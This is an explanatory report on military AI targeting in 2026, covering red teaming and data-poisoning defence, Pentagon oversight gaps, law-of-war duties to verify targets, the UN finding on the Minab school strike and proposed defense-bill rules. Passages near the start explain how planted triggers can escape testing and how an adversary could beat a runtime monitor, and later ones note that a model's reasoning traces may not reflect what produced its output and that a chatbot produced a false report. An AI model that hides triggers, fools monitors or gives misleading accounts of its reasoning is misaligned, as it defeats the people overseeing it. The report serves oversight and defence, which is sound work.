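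SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a four-stage plan. After four months of preparation, teams spend nine months testing self-driving ground vehicles in four exercises, repeat the process with drones, and then write up the lessons. Bastian said earlier work had concentrated too much on the model, when an enemy could also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, the data pipeline or the radio links. The use of decoys and false signals in the past few years suggests he is right.

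SABER has been slow to produce public evidence. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, 11 months after the announcement. DARPA does not appear to have published any results by early December. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) also limits the program to "discriminative AI", which covers models that classify things, and excludes language models. SABER may therefore reveal a good deal about detectors on drones, but the Minab record and the chatbot's report on the Chinese ship are outside its scope.

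Red teams can find weaknesses but can't prove that none exist. If 30 attempts to fool a system all fail, the success rate of such attempts could still be nearly 10 percent, and an enemy may think of a method the testers never tried. Hidden triggers are even harder to rule out by testing, because a patch of 10 by 10 squares in eight colors has about 2 × 10^90 possible patterns. The National Academies call testing every trigger intractable and recommend restricting access to the training data.

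For attacks that degrade a model's overall performance, they also recommend a monitor that checks the model during use. Testers can plant a trigger of their own to see whether the monitor reacts. This is a sensible test, but an enemy who saved a trigger for one important day could do the damage before the monitor had enough outcomes to detect the attack.

Test results also go out of date. Browne and Bailey note that an AI system may need thousands of test cases and can stop being ready for use after it enters service, for example when someone retrains it. The NSA guidance calls for new verification whenever developers add data. If an army retrains its detectors overnight, it has to repeat the tests before morning, so most of them must be automated and a human red team could take part only occasionally.

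### Is anyone watching the alarms?

Someone has to be responsible for running these checks and acting on the results. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026 by Congress's audit office, examines how the Pentagon applies its own rules on responsible AI. The office asked 10 parts of the department about one AI project each, such as automatic target recognition. Seven respondents said staff would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Four said their offices had not identified the project's operational risks.

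As the GAO cautions, ten projects can't represent the 378 the Pentagon had counted by February 2026. The survey took place in the summer of 2025, before the war with Iran and before Central Command added checks to Maven. "Continuous monitoring" could mean anything from a daily comparison with confirmed outcomes to a status indicator showing that the software is running.

The Pentagon's responsible AI division had filled only 3 of its 10 positions by February 2026, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. A council meant to share solutions across the department did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials in four of the surveyed offices said such collaboration could have helped with problems they had at the time.

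## Who is required to check the data before an attack?

International law requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to check that the target is a military objective, not a civilian or a civilian object. The main written rule, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I (a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions), requires them to "do everything feasible to verify" this. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

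Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the treaty, but the duty still binds both as customary law, the rules that states generally follow and accept as law. The International Committee of the Red Cross lists it as Rule 16 in its 2005 study of customary law. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual also requires feasible precautions to verify targets. A 2023 revision added an instruction for commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

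The duty to check the data falls on people, not on software or the company that sells it. Several people share this duty, and each may rely on someone else's work. A committee that advised the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia on NATO's 1999 air war wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets. It also thought that senior leaders should not face criminal charges over the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, because another agency had given them wrong information. By that reasoning, a state can fail to verify a target without any one person committing a crime.

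### What is feasible when a record is old?

The treaty does not define "feasible". When Britain ratified it, it declared that the word means what is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A crew with two minutes to stop a missile launch therefore has to do less checking than a staff that has had a building on its target list for weeks.

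Commanders are legally judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time. This standard protects an officer who made an honest mistake that a reasonable check would not have revealed. It offers less protection if nobody checked and the target was a school with a website and a painted sports field.

Article 52 of the same treaty adds that planners who are in doubt must presume that a building normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school, is not in military use. An outdated record can keep this rule from applying, because a planner who reads "naval facility" may have no doubt. Showing the record's age could raise doubt. The reported alerts before the Minab strike therefore matter legally, because commanders who received software warnings to re-verify their intelligence can't easily argue that they had no reason to question it.

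The law also sets no maximum error rate for a targeting system. If nobody knows the rate, a commander has little basis for treating a recommendation as verification, but can have analysts estimate the rate by checking a random sample. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 buildings and analysts spend two hours on each of 50 chosen at random, or 100 staff hours in total. If 3 of the 50 turn out to be civilian, the whole list probably contains about 60 such mistakes, and attacking the rest unchecked would be hard to defend. If all 50 are military, the error rate could still be nearly 6 percent, so planners would still have to check individual sites when they have time.

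### The UN mission's findings on Minab

In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission said it had "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed war crimes in two strikes that killed at least 178 civilians, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). One hit the Minab school. In the other, a missile scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes in Lamerd, killing 22 people, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

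The mission concluded that the Tomahawk was aimed at the school. If so, the missile did not miss a target elsewhere on the base, and the question is why someone chose that building. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) quotes the finding for Minab as "the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack" that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects.

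A missile aimed at one building can legally count as an indiscriminate attack, because the term includes attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, and a school in ordinary use isn't one. The more serious accusation, that planners deliberately attacked civilians, would require evidence that they knew what the building was. The mission chose the lesser accusation, which suggests that it did not find such evidence.

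The finding can be challenged on what the planners knew. Failing to verify a target can breach the law of war without being a war crime, and ordinary carelessness is usually not enough for a conviction. Recklessness, which means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway, may be enough under customary law, though courts differ on the standard. An old database entry alone suggests carelessness. The case for recklessness is much stronger if commanders knowingly bypassed warnings about that entry, but a prosecutor would have to prove who saw the warnings and what they covered.

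The mission wrote to the US government three times and got no reply, according to Shalev, and no American official had responded to the finding when it came out. Admiral Cooper had told Congress in May that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile. He thereby conceded that the missile was American, but not that anyone broke the law. The mission also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity, the Associated Press reports, so it can't easily be dismissed as favoring Tehran.

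### What US rules cover

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, first published in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and sets up a review process for autonomous weapons. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems*, the directive covers weapons that select or engage targets with some autonomy, but not software that analyzes intelligence, suggests targets or ranks courses of action. It therefore doesn't require a senior review of a program that advises an officer to strike a school, though it may require one before the military fields a missile that picks its own target.

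The gap rests on an assumption that decision support leaves human judgment intact because a person still decides. Rosen and Anderson-Samways reply that the system has already shaped the options that person sees. The experiments on automation bias support this argument, at least when people have no separate evidence to check. Decision support is still subject to the law of war, which applies to every attack, and to the Pentagon's general principles for responsible AI. But those principles are less specific, and the GAO found that offices apply them unevenly.

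Hegseth's AI strategy, a memo of January 9, 2026, prioritizes speed, arguing that moving too slowly is riskier than deploying AI that is imperfectly aligned with its users' intentions. It aims to have new commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release, a third as long as Maven's routine development and testing cycle in 2024. It treats slow testing and certification as possible obstacles and creates a board that can waive requirements not written into law. The board can't waive the law of war or tests that Congress has made mandatory.

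The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 provides for a team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect this work to take time. The act also stops the defense secretary from eliminating certain red teams that support operational testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. But the act can't guarantee that enough people remain to run the tests.

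In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent testing office cut from 94 people to about 45. The Pentagon said a review had found redundant and nonessential work, and it expected to save about $300 million a year. The latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A cut of that size while the military is adopting AI faster will probably weaken testing, although removing duplicated work would not necessarily do so.

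The administration has also tried to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, whose staff it had already reduced. Congress must first repeal the requirement for the center, a Pentagon official told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*). Hegseth has defended looser rules for the use of force as a way to make troops more lethal. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) notes that the policies on reducing civilian harm formally remain in place, but the resources for them have shrunk drastically since early 2025.

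### The defense bill for 2027

Both chambers of Congress have drafted rules on AI in targeting as part of the annual defense bill. The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would close the gap in Directive 3000.09 most directly. It would require the Pentagon to update its policies to cover AI that can "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. The new policies would have to set requirements for testing, human involvement, records and "rapid revalidation", which would matter whenever a model is retrained or replaced. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute says this would be a "big change". But the Pentagon would write most of the details, and another section of the bill would require it to deploy new AI models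 faster.

The Senate committee's version is more specific. It covers autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting, and would require commanders to be able to supervise and stop the use of force. Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The testing office would check that the systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, even though the budget request would cut most of the office's funding. Staff would learn to question and override the output, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses.

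Just Security notes that the Senate proposals do not specify how much time and information a reviewer needs, and that they focus on the final decision to use force. The Minab entry went wrong years before that decision. An officer could supervise the whole attack with full power to stop it, and so satisfy a rule about human control, without knowing that the building was a school.

In mid-October, the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's was still the committee version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated December 8, appears to be the negotiated version, since it refers to a joint explanatory statement. It includes a pilot program for automated data security in AI systems and a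 demonstration of a "warfighting data ecosystem". Data security tools typically look for exposed data and improper access, so they, like signature checks, would probably not flag an old entry that nobody had changed.

### Comparing the main proposals

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to buy only decision support systems that meet standards for reliability and resistance to manipulation. They also want lawyers to review these systems the way they review new weapons. Setting the standard is difficult. For AI systems that use force, Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill suggests an error rate no higher than that of trained people. If people err in 2 percent of cases, a system would have to pass about 150 tests in a row before testers could be 95 percent confident that it does no worse.

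A test at purchase also covers only the system the military bought, so each replacement model would need its own test. In a sworn statement in June 2026, the Pentagon's AI chief said a version of Grok had contributed to Maven workflows used to deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Maven had relied on a different company's model not long before.

A mandatory re-verification rule would require expiry dates for old target records. None of the main Senate proposals, as Just Security describes them, contains such a rule. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill comes close because it would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for review, but an outdated entry may not look uncertain or anomalous.

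Better records would help investigators more than they would help the people under attack. Senator Mark Kelly's bill requires the military to keep records of targeting decisions, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways want logs and readable traces of a model's reasoning. A log of what the screen displayed is more useful for judging an officer's decision than the model's written reasoning. The log would show whether the officer saw the age of a record, whereas the reasoning is more output from the same model and may not explain what produced the recommendation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want one named person in the chain of command to be accountable for each engagement that uses AI-generated targets, which would make it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else had checked.

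In a pause after grave harm, the military would stop using the suspect process until it understood the failure, much as an aircraft type is grounded after a crash. A complete halt would hamper a military at war. At the average rate in Iran, a two-day halt would have delayed about 680 strikes. A narrower pause could cover only planned targets with old records, so that forces could still attack newly found launchers. If 9,000 of the 13,000 targets were planned, a two-day pause of this kind would have delayed at most about 470 strikes.

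The table compares how these measures might have affected the two best-documented failures of 2026.

| Measure | Minab school | False report on the Chinese ship |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability standards at purchase | Little effect, because the military's own record was wrong | Might have helped, if the tests covered misread documents |
| Re-verification of old targets | Would probably have prevented the strike, if it required fresh evidence | No effect, because the report was new |
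| Records of what the system showed | No effect beforehand, but would help establish who saw which warnings | Could have let officers trace the claim to a chatbot, if the record traveled with the report |
| Pause after grave harm | Too late for the school, but might protect other sites on the list | No effect, because nobody was harmed |

Re-verification has the strongest case as a way to prevent another Minab, but an army would also need source records to catch a mistake like the one about the ship.

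### Would more checks slow forces facing a fast enemy?

The main objection to these proposals is that the checks would take too long in a war with an enemy such as China. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine that a targeting system built for counterinsurgency is unlikely to be useful in such a fast, large war. Counterinsurgency planners could sometimes watch one house for days, but against China they might face thousands of targets at once, including missiles that could destroy their own bases within minutes. William Bender, a former chief information officer of the Air Force, supports congressional oversight but worries that restrictions would not loosen quickly enough as the technology improves.

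Some proposed checks would be slow. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want people to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the process. With six stages and five minutes per review, 1,000 targets would take 500 staff hours. A military under missile attack does not have that time, and officers required to do the reviews anyway would be tempted to click through them.

The duty to verify already allows for urgency, though, because it requires only what is feasible. Planners can also check most buildings before a war. If each check took two hours, 100 analysts working eight hours a day could check 9,000 planned targets in about 23 working days. Once the fighting started, they would need to recheck only the entries that had expired or that new evidence called into question. China would also be better equipped than Iran to supply decoys and false signals, so a force that dropped its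 checks to keep up could waste scarce missiles on them.

The objection is therefore weak for buildings, unless the enemy chooses when the war begins. If China started a war, planners might have to attack some sites before anyone could recheck them. The law would allow for that if they had used the available time for checking.
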